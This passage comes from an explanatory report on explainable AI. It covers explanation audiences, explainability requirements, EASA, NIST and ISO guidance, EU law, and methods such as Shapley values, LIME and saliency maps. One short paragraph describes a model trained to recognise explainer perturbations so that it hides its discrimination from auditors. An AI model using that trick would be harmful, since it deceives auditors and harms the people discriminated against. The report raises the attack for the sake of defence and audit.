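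An engineer can use the model to find out where an explanation failed. The lender could ask applicants what would happen if they paid off their debts. Those who expect to get the loan have not understood the refusal, so the lender should improve the explanation. If applicants answer correctly but still complain, rewriting the explanation will not help, and the lender should look at the decision itself. When an employee passes an explanation on to a regulator or customer, each step has to work for both the employee and the recipient, so there are twice as many places where it can fail.

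### Where audiences conflict

An explanation with enough detail for an auditor may take an operator too long to compute or read. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. One who did not work with live transactions was content to run a computation overnight. Another said nobody would use a tool that took an hour. A consultant who certifies AI systems described giving end users a simple reason, such as a low balance, and giving a more technical explanation to developers and auditors who traced the decision further back.

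Preece and colleagues propose an explanation in layers, so that each recipient can go into as much detail as they need. Their example is a system that identifies wildlife in photographs. One layer is a heatmap for the label "gorilla", another names the gorilla features in the highlighted regions, and a third contains examples showing that the system does not mistake people for gorillas. They did not test the proposal, but linking each layer to the one beneath it is useful because a short reason given to the customer could otherwise be as unfaithful as the lender's debt letter.

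Explaining decisions can also conflict with confidentiality. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that they worried about privacy, since explanations can reveal information about a model or its training data. Explanations can expose trade secrets too. A competitor would learn the lender's entire decision rule from the sentence "any missed payment leads to refusal, and high debt alone never does".

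Langer and colleagues add that people who understand a selection test may be able to game it. A borrower who knew which two credit bureaus the lender checks could take risky loans only from firms that report to neither. But an applicant who starts paying bills on time is doing what the lender wants. Gaming is a danger mainly when people can change a feature without changing the risk it is meant to measure. Even then, the lender can tell applicants the reasons for their own refusals and show the full rule to an auditor in confidence.

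The conflict between reassurance and warning may be the hardest to settle. Deployers want people to accept a system, while operators need to know when to doubt it. Langer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which extra information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. One of Hoffman's participants said of companies promoting AI that "no one wanted to talk about the warts or the limitations". A team that judges explanations by how much they raise acceptance has a reason to remove warnings. Explanations for anyone who can override an output should put warning ahead of reassurance, because an operator who never doubts the system adds no protection against its errors.

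### Who gets explanations in practice

Newman's argument that explainability mostly serves engineers is based on interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. Of the eight deployments that their paper tabulates, five served machine-learning engineers, three served domain experts such as loan officers, and none served the people affected. One firm showed feature attributions for credit-risk models to analysts and decision-makers, and hoped eventually to show them to applicants too.

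Besides the obstacles that Newman reports, explanations often contradicted domain experts, in part because models had learned spurious correlations. Organisations therefore preferred to have their own staff look at the explanations first. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was too slow and kept selecting the same unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premiums. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explainability than most organisations are.

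Recent studies suggest that more kinds of employee now receive explanations. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about their article recommendation software. No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, and engineers mostly found faults by checking individual cases by hand. Three organisations had built dashboards that helped editors see and question the software's recommendations.

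Readers got much less. Some interviewees feared explanations would provoke complaints, and others doubted that readers wanted them. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. That is weak evidence that readers don't care, since they may not know there is anything to ask about. The result also may not apply to lending, where the stakes are higher than in news recommendation.

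Regulation has made auditors and regulators an important audience for explanations in finance. One professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues said explainability was mostly for the regulator. Business teams also received explanations but could not always use them. One team did not understand a data scientist's feature-attribution plots because it was used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models, so the data scientist had to sort the features by hand into those with a linear, inverse or complex effect. The study did not include customers, and most of its participants worked in Europe, where the rules are strict.

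The audience has therefore probably widened from engineers to their colleagues and supervisors, while the people affected by decisions still rarely receive explanations directly. The studies cannot establish a trend, because they cover different industries and none measured how common each use is. Engineers may not be getting the explanations they need either, since 73% of the practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reported low satisfaction with the explanation methods they used.

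Telling developers to serve other audiences may not be enough. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports two controlled experiments in which 194 developers with no special training in explaining AI to users designed explanations for a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. Some of their explanations contained technical errors or medical jargon, or ignored how clinicians would use the tool. The most common fault was writing for other developers. The researchers conclude that explainability policies, even when enforced, will not produce good explanations for users unless developers also get training, tools or practical support.

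## How does a need for explanation become a checkable requirement?

An engineer cannot test software against an applicant's question, "What should I do next?" Someone must first turn the need behind the question into an explainability requirement, a checkable statement of what the system must explain, to whom, when and how well. For example, the lender could write, "Every refusal letter shall name the smallest set of changes to the applicant's record that would lead to acceptance."

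The loan model refuses six of the eight possible applicants. For each refused applicant, an engineer can make the changes named in the letter, run the model again, and check that the score falls below 0.5 and that no smaller set of changes is enough. A letter that gives debt as the reason fails this check for all six.

### Explainability as a quality to specify and test

Requirements engineers call a quality attribute such as explainability a non-functional requirement, because it concerns how well a system works rather than which functions it has. They find out what people need (elicitation), check the requirements for conflicts (analysis), write them down (specification), and check that the written version still matches the need (validation). Testers can then compare the finished system with the specification.

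*Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* (Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, 2026) reviews research on explainability requirements for machine learning. Most of the studies it covers deal with elicitation and analysis, and few with the later steps of specification or validation. The AI specialists interviewed for the paper handled explainability case by case. They found it hard to decide how much explanation each audience needed and had no standard way to document the decision.

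Mancine and colleagues are developing a process that adds roles, tasks and documents for explainability to an existing development method. Only two specialists have assessed it, and they assessed only an early part, so its value in real projects is not yet known.

Leue and colleagues list what a specification should cover. The system needs a way to produce explanations, and models of its users, its surroundings and itself. Each explanation must be correct and in a form its audience can understand. Its timing and scope should be adjustable, with the scope ranging from a single output to general behaviour. The most demanding item is "explanation goodness", which requires an explanation to be correct and to measurably improve people's understanding. A team would need to check the explanation against the model for correctness and test with people whether it improves their understanding.

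Leue's team wants explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system. This correctness requirement is difficult to meet with machine learning. An engineer can derive "either missed payment is enough for a refusal" from the loan formula. With a large neural network, the engineer usually cannot derive a short reason from the parameters, and so has to estimate how faithful an explanation is.

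The team also proposes making correctness part of the definition of an explanation. The lender's debt letter would then not count as an explanation. For testing, it is more practical to treat the letter as an explanation that fails the test for correctness. The list is drawn from earlier literature and two invented traffic scenarios, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about what works.

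Making a system explainable usually worsens some other quality of the system. Explanations take time to compute and read, and data kept so that someone can explain a decision later may include personal information. Mancine and colleagues also mention a trade-off between interpretability and performance, and they warn that adding explainability late can affect the choice of model and the architecture. A specification should therefore limit these effects, for example by setting a maximum delay, a maximum explanation length or a date for deleting records.

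### What NIST and ISO/IEC provide

NIST published a short general framework in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021):

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
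- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The debt letter satisfies the explanation principle, which requires only that the system give some reason. It probably satisfies the meaningful principle too, because applicants can easily understand it, but it fails the explanation accuracy principle.

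The knowledge-limits principle covers a different kind of error, in which a system gives an output without the information it needs. Suppose an applicant has no credit history at all. The loan model records no missed payments and, if the applicant has no high debt, gives a score of 0.1, the same score as for someone who had paid every bill for 20 years. The explanation "no missed payments" would be faithful to the model, but the lender should have known that the model had no credit history to base the score on.

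The principles do not specify how accurate or understandable an explanation must be, so engineers still have to set those levels. The ISO/IEC specification TS 6254:2025, published in September 2025, is more detailed, but it mainly describes approaches and offers guidance on choosing among them.

The catalogue starts with the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, system integrators, auditors and people subject to an AI system's decisions. It then covers eight stages of the system's life cycle: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

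For design, verification and deployment, the specification separates working on the explanation component from using explanations to help with the rest of the system. The lender's engineers, for example, have to test the software that writes refusal letters, and they might also want to use those letters to look for faults in the loan model. If they skip the tests, the debt letter could lead them to look for a fault that does not exist.

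The specification also classifies the properties of explanation methods and of the needs they serve. An engineer could use this classification as a form. For the refusal letter, the audience has no technical expertise, the activity is deciding what to do next, the scope is one decision, and the form is text. Other entries cover how complete and how deep the explanation should be. In the lender's case, a complete letter would name both missed payments. Filling in these entries makes it harder to forget something, but it does not set a threshold that the explanation must meet.

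### EASA's explanations for two audiences

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards requirements that a regulator could check. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, with 19 numbered explainability objectives. The paper is not law, and EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has already used such objectives to set conditions for individual certification projects.

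Issue 02 separates explanations by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need in-depth knowledge of the system's design and past behaviour. "Operational" explainability is for users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to know how the system reached a given result, in terms that help them do their task.

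Whether a system needs operational explanations depends on what it does. A system that only helps a pilot perceive things, for example by highlighting other aircraft, belongs to Level 1A, and existing rules for cockpit displays are enough. From Level 1B up, where the system helps a person choose what to do, EASA expects explanations designed for that person. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so it needs no operational explanations, but engineers and investigators still need explanations for their own work.

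| Objectives | Subject | What the company seeking approval should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Technical audiences | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, describe their needs, and document the methods that will meet them |
| EXP-04 | Confidence | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-08 | Monitoring | Make the system check that inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and record the results |
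| EXP-09 | Records | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it |
| EXP-10 | Users' needs | Describe the need for explanation for each output that matters to the user's task |
| EXP-11 and EXP-12 | Understandability and relevance | Give clear explanations that help users judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Level of abstraction | Set the amount of detail, and let users change it if the system can be customised |
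| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Timeliness | Decide when explanations appear, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Validity | Ensure that the explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Warnings | Train users to respond to monitoring results, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions |

A company could fully meet EXP-04 to EXP-08, which are objectives for technical audiences, and know when its system was unsure or outside its limits without knowing why it had produced any particular output. These objectives are closer to NIST's knowledge limits. EXP-02 concerns reasons more directly. Its explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviours.

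EASA also treats "learning assurance" as a prerequisite for explainability. Learning assurance is evidence that training has produced a model that meets its requirements and performs well on new data. This order makes sense because an accurate explanation does not make an unreliable model safe to use.

EXP-09 is the most concrete of the technical objectives. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue as long as the system operates. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and see when communication between the user and the system broke down. On an aircraft, the data should be on a memory device that can survive a crash.

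These records can conflict with privacy because EASA says they may need to include voice communications and images of what users did at their workstations. A company would have to specify who may retrieve them, for what purpose and for how long. EASA notes that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, but pilots may reasonably want that limit in writing.

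### Five attributes of an operational explanation

EASA says that explainability has to be "operationalised" before anyone can measure it, and it proposes five attributes for the explanations that users receive.

**Understandability** means that users perceive the explanation correctly, comprehend it in the context of their task and can act on it. An explanation is not understandable in this sense if a pilot understands every word but cannot tell what to do next.

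**Relevance** means that users can judge from the explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation could include the system's goal, the factors and trade-offs behind the decision, and the data sources. If the sources are missing, for example, two pilots looking at different weather data could disagree about a proposal without realising why.

**Level of abstraction** is the amount of detail in an explanation. It should depend on the user's expertise, available time and trust in the system. A detailed explanation can aid understanding but adds to the user's workload, while a very short one may leave the user confused.

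EASA's paper observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while users who do not may want more. A designer who follows this too closely would give the least information to the people most likely to over-rely on the system. It would be safer to show every user the warnings and reasons for doubt, and to shorten other details.

**Timeliness** covers when an explanation appears and the order of its parts. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew needs to know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may be more useful afterwards. Training also provides what EASA calls "latent explainability", since users who already know how a system works can often infer the reason for its behaviour themselves.

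**Validity** corresponds to faithfulness and gets much less attention. Under EXP-17, which is one sentence long, the company should ensure that the explanation for each output relevant to the task is valid. Issue 02 suggests means of compliance for the other four attributes, but not for validity. A company could show that pilots understand an explanation and receive it on time, but it would have no agreed way to show that the explanation is true.

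Evidence that an AI agent plans well can easily be mistaken for evidence that its explanations are valid. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out the case for trusting a simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents control air traffic. It argues that the validity of the agents' explanations "naturally comes from" assessments in which people judge their planning. An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is sensible, but a sensible plan doesn't establish the agent's reasons for choosing it. Engineers can make a better check by using the project's logs to compare the stated plan with the agent's later instructions, though even a perfect match would not show why the agent chose that plan.

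Regulators can also rely on evidence other than explanations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures when a model's logic cannot be fully understood. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. One project involved a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. None of this evidence explains an individual recommendation. The network had a low safety classification and the pilot always made the decision, so the same evidence might not be enough for a more critical system.

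### An assistant that proposes a diversion airport

Issue 02 gives a cognitive assistant that proposes a diversion airport as an example of Level 1B. Suppose that thunderstorms have closed the destination, and an assistant based on a trained model proposes an airport called East. An airport called North is ten minutes nearer, but the crosswind there is above the aircraft's limit and the wet runway is too short. The assistant displays:

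"East: 25 minutes, fuel reserve intact. North is 10 minutes nearer, but the crosswind exceeds limits and the wet runway is too short."

A specification might begin with the sentence "The assistant shall explain its recommendations to the pilot in a clear and timely manner." Two testers could disagree about whether the same display complies with it. The table replaces this sentence with a requirement for each attribute. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would derive them from its safety assessment and simulator trials.

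| Attribute | Vague requirement | Checkable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation shall be clear. | After reading it once in a simulator, at least 19 of 20 airline pilots can state why the assistant chose the airport and why it rejected the nearest one. |
| Relevance | The explanation shall be useful. | Pilots using it reject at least 18 of 20 unsuitable proposals planted by testers, and accept at least 18 of 20 suitable ones. |
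| Level of abstraction | The explanation shall contain the right amount of detail. | The first screen has at most 25 words, and one press opens a comparison of all candidate airports. |
| Timeliness | The explanation shall appear promptly. | In 99% of test runs, the short explanation appears within 1 second of the proposal, and further detail within 2 seconds of a request. |
| Validity | The explanation shall be accurate. | In at least 990 of 1,000 test cases, the assistant still rejects the nearest airport while any one of the stated reasons remains, and proposes it once testers remove them all. |

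The relevance requirement includes suitable proposals because a pilot who rejected everything would otherwise pass. Testers should also run the same cases with pilots who see no explanation, since experienced pilots might spot most bad proposals without one.

Twenty pilots is a small sample for the understandability test. A display with a true success rate of only 78% would still pass about one time in twenty. A team that needs more certainty has to specify a larger trial as well as a pass mark.

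The validity test would catch two kinds of false explanation. If the display mentioned only the crosswind, testers would remove the crosswind and find that the assistant still rejected North because of its runway. If the display added an invented reason, such as a shortage of hotel rooms, testers would remove the crosswind and the runway problem but not the shortage, and find that the assistant now proposed North.

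Changing one reason at a time would be misleading, as clearing one missed payment was in the loan model, because North would remain unsuitable after either change and neither reason would seem to matter. The test assumes that each stated reason is enough on its own to rule out the airport. If the reasons matter only in combination, the display has to show this and the team has to write a different test. Testers must also avoid impossible weather, which can make a model behave in ways it never would in flight.

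The requirements can conflict even in this small example. The display has 23 words. If North also lacked fire cover, a faithful explanation would need another phrase, which would exceed the 25-word limit. Leaving out a reason would keep the display short but fail the validity test. The team could raise the limit, or show "and one other reason" on the display and apply the validity test to the full list of reasons. The team should decide before testing, because otherwise a programmer will probably make the choice without realising it.

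The table covers only what the pilot needs. An investigator would need the weather forecast the assistant had when it made its proposal, since a later forecast could make a reasonable proposal look wrong. The assistant should also warn the pilot when it is working outside the conditions it was designed for, such as when it has no recent weather data for any of the airports.

### What has changed since Issue 02

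On 10 November 2025, EASA followed Issue 02 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the proposed framework includes explainability. A second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation rules. The main change for companies is in legal status, since EASA has moved from describing what it may expect to proposing regulatory material.

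EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds Level 3 applications, whose users may be elsewhere or absent, according to EASA's announcement (2026). The consultation ran until 12 August 2026, and EASA's consultation page still labels the text as proposed.

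*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, says the division between the two audiences remains. It also describes a new arrangement in which a remote person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. That person will not have been following events, so an explanation would have to describe the situation before giving the reason for the alert.

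In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) repeats that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The grouping of the objectives may change. A slide by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, seems to move an ethics objective about interaction with AI into the explainability group. A company that cites "EXP-17" in a specification should therefore name the issue of the document it comes from.

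### The legal minimum in the EU

The AI Act applies to aviation mainly through EASA's rules, but more directly to the lender. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanation, each for a different audience.

Article 13 requires a provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to make the system transparent enough for customers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

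Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For the lender, these people would include the loan officers. A loan officer who sees only a score of 0.8 would have trouble meeting these requirements.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most Annex III systems. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide this right elsewhere.

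The Act's dates need checking before anyone plans around them. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 86, and Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III uses, from 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products had until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed in November 2025, has later dates for the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. These are 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

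The Omnibus proposal delays parts of Chapter III of the Act, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. That right could therefore apply before the duties that help a lender provide an explanation, although it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Chapter III. Article 113 of the current consolidated Act sets the dates.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) notes that the legal status of a right to an explanation has long been controversial. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

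A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation would not be enough.

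The company could not refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the customer should see. An organisation therefore needs a full and accurate account of its system even if it expects to keep part of that account confidential.

A business that supplies scores to lenders may also be accountable for them. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes an earlier Court ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract. US lenders have a separate duty to give reasons when they refuse credit.

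The Court also suggested that, for this kind of profiling, it could be enough to explain to people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An engineer can test such an explanation by changing the data and running the model again, but has to choose the changes carefully.

The lender could truthfully write to the applicant with all three features that no single change would have made a difference, and the applicant might conclude that nothing would have helped. The requirement has to cover combinations of changes, so that the lender also writes that clearing both files would have led to acceptance.

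## What do the main explanation methods compute?

A lender that has written a checkable requirement for its refusal letters still needs a method to produce the letters' content. Different methods can give different but correct reasons for the same refusal because they compute different quantities.

| Family | What it needs | What it produces | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | One case, a baseline and many runs of the model | A share of the score for each feature | Developer: what raised this score? |
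| Local surrogate | One case and many runs on altered copies of it | A simple model that imitates the original near that case | Domain expert: what matters for cases like this? |
| Gradients and saliency maps | One case and access to the model's internals | A number for each input, often shown as a heatmap | Developer: is the model using the background of the photo? |
| Counterfactual | One case and a desired outcome | A changed case that gets that outcome | Applicant: what would have to be different? |
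| Training-data attribution | One output, the training data and usually the internals | A ranking of training examples | Developer: which examples led to this error? |
| Concept-based | The internals and often examples of a concept | A score for a concept such as "stripes" | Domain expert: does the model use the signs I would use? |
| Interpretable model | Training data and a limit on the model's form | The decision rule itself | Auditor: what does the model do for everyone? |

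### Sharing out the score

Shapley values are a form of feature attribution. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had cooperated. In a model, the features are the players and the output is what they share. The method adds an applicant's features one at a time and credits each with any resulting change in the score. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order.

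Let d be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

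To calculate v(S), we have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. In the loan example, we give absent features the value 0. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the method to financial text, calls this version the baseline Shapley value because a baseline value, here 0, replaces the value of each absent feature.

The baseline applicant, with none of the features, scores 0.1 and the refused applicant scores 0.8, so the features have 0.7 to share.

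| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.2** |

Whichever missed payment is added first raises the maximum from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25. Shapley values therefore handle this redundancy much better than clearing one file at a time.

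Only this formula has all four properties listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The values add up to the difference from the baseline. Features with identical roles get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets none. If v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's value for v is the sum of its values for those functions.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee built SHAP, a family of methods for explaining models, on Shapley's result. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) describes Shapley values as now the de facto standard for tabular data.

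Exact values can take a lot of computing because the formula covers every subset of the features. The loan model has only eight subsets, but the number doubles with every added feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Software therefore usually samples some of the subsets, so two runs can give slightly different values. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP method uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

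The value of 0.25 for A is an average over imagined arrival orders, only some of which match the applicant's real situation. People easily misread it as the amount by which the score would fall if the first file were cleared, but the score would stay at 0.8. Sarpong and Commey list this misreading among the mistakes they have seen in published applied work.

### How the baseline changes the answer

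The four properties guarantee a unique division only after someone has chosen v, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the features. The table shows the refused applicant's Shapley values under four comparisons.

| Compared with | Score there | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the features | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| An applicant with high debt only | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
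| An applicant with a missed payment on the first file only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The average of all eight possible applicants | 0.575 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |

Every row is correct, and the values in each row add up to the difference between 0.8 and the comparison score. But debt ranks first in the last two rows, so a lender could defend its misleading debt letter with correct arithmetic by choosing one of those comparisons.

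The comparison with the debt-only applicant comes closest to explaining the refusal. That applicant has the highest score the lender accepts, so the values show what separates the refused applicant from someone who was only just accepted.

US credit rules leave a similar choice open. Lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote official guidance that suggests two ways to find them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could follow the guidance and give the same person different reasons.

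Zero is a convenient baseline, but some quantities, such as density, cannot be zero. For these, *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical processes, recommends a mean value. It also recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. In its experiments, changing the baseline made little difference to the measured faithfulness of the explanations, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that the engineer chose the right baseline.

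Many versions fill in absent features with values from the data instead of a fixed baseline. The marginal version takes these values from other people's records without matching them to the features that are present. This can create impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may mean very little.

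The conditional version avoids this by using only values that fit the features already present, but it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a new loan model reads only the first credit file, and the two files always agree in the lender's data. A missed payment in the second file then implies one in the first, so the conditional version gives the two files equal credit, while the marginal version gives the second file none.

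A developer looking for a fault in the model usually needs the marginal version. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know which facts about a person help predict the model's output. For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal version by default and also discussing the conditional version where features are closely related. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight variants, so stating only that Shapley values were used does not fully describe a method.

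Even before these choices, the lender has to decide which output to explain and what counts as a feature. If the lender explains the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the values against the all-zero baseline become 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If the lender merges the two files into "any missed payment", that feature gets 0.5 of the score and debt still gets 0.2. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes both choices, along with the baseline and the way of removing features.

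### Imitating the model near one case

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one for cases similar to the one that needs explaining. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the case. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

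Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z of the input, π(z) weights z by its closeness to that input, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. The explanation consists of the feature weights in g.

The weights depend on how far the neighbourhood extends. If it contains only the refused applicant and the three copies with one feature cleared, a weighted sum fits perfectly with weights of 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. Debt seems to be the only feature that matters. If the neighbourhood contains all eight possible applicants with equal weight, the best fit is

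g = 0.225 + 0.25·A + 0.25·B + 0.2·C

These weights look more sensible, but g is wrong by 0.125 for all eight applicants, because a sum cannot represent the rule that either missed payment is enough. For someone with one missed payment and no high debt, the real model gives 0.6, a refusal, but g gives 0.475, which would mean acceptance.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite LIME's neighbourhood as an example of a setting whose meaning nobody has specified. A user can change the neighbourhood and get a different explanation without knowing what the setting is supposed to control. In their survey, 26.5% of respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

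Fitting a local surrogate with one particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity produces Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a variant of SHAP, estimates them this way.

LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, which is useful when a supplier keeps the model closed. However, they have to run the model many times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is demanding for small, low-power medical devices.

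A more serious problem for auditors is that a dishonest company can train a model to recognise the altered copies, because many of them look nothing like real people. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack of this kind on LIME and KernelSHAP, in which a model discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the altered copies. An auditor who suspects such an attack should test the model on realistic cases.

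### Slopes and heatmaps

A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to test every combination. Gradient methods use the model's internals to take a shortcut. A gradient measures how quickly the output would change with a tiny change in each input, and a neural network can supply the gradients for all pixels in a single backward calculation. The simplest saliency map shows the size of each gradient as brightness:

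saliencyᵢ = | ∂f / ∂xᵢ |

The effect of a tiny change in an input can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, so x has a large effect. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a slope of about 0.034, so a saliency map would show x as unimportant there.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

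IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the example, this gives the full 0.993. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

The baseline again affects the result. Many implementations use a black image, so a completely black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, however much the model relies on it. A black baseline would therefore be a poor choice for a classifier that looks for dark moles. Sarpong and Commey consider a blurred or average image more appropriate for most photographs. The choice of path also matters, because a straight line from a black image passes through unnaturally dim pictures, and the model may behave strangely on them.

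Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of larger image regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of maps, each responding to some visual pattern. For a given label, Grad-CAM weights each map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap is easier to read than one made of separate pixels, but it cannot show fine detail.

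Heatmap methods are useful to a developer checking whether a classifier is using a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. They show much less about how the model uses the highlighted region. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. People who saw only the husky heatmap might conclude that the network had recognised a dog for good reasons.

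Gradients are a bad fit for the loan model. Its features can only be 0 or 1, so a tiny change has no meaning. Even if the features could take values in between, A and B would stay equal along the whole straight line from 0 to 1, where max(A, B) has no single slope. The division of credit between A and B would then depend on how the software breaks the tie.

### Finding a change that would alter the decision

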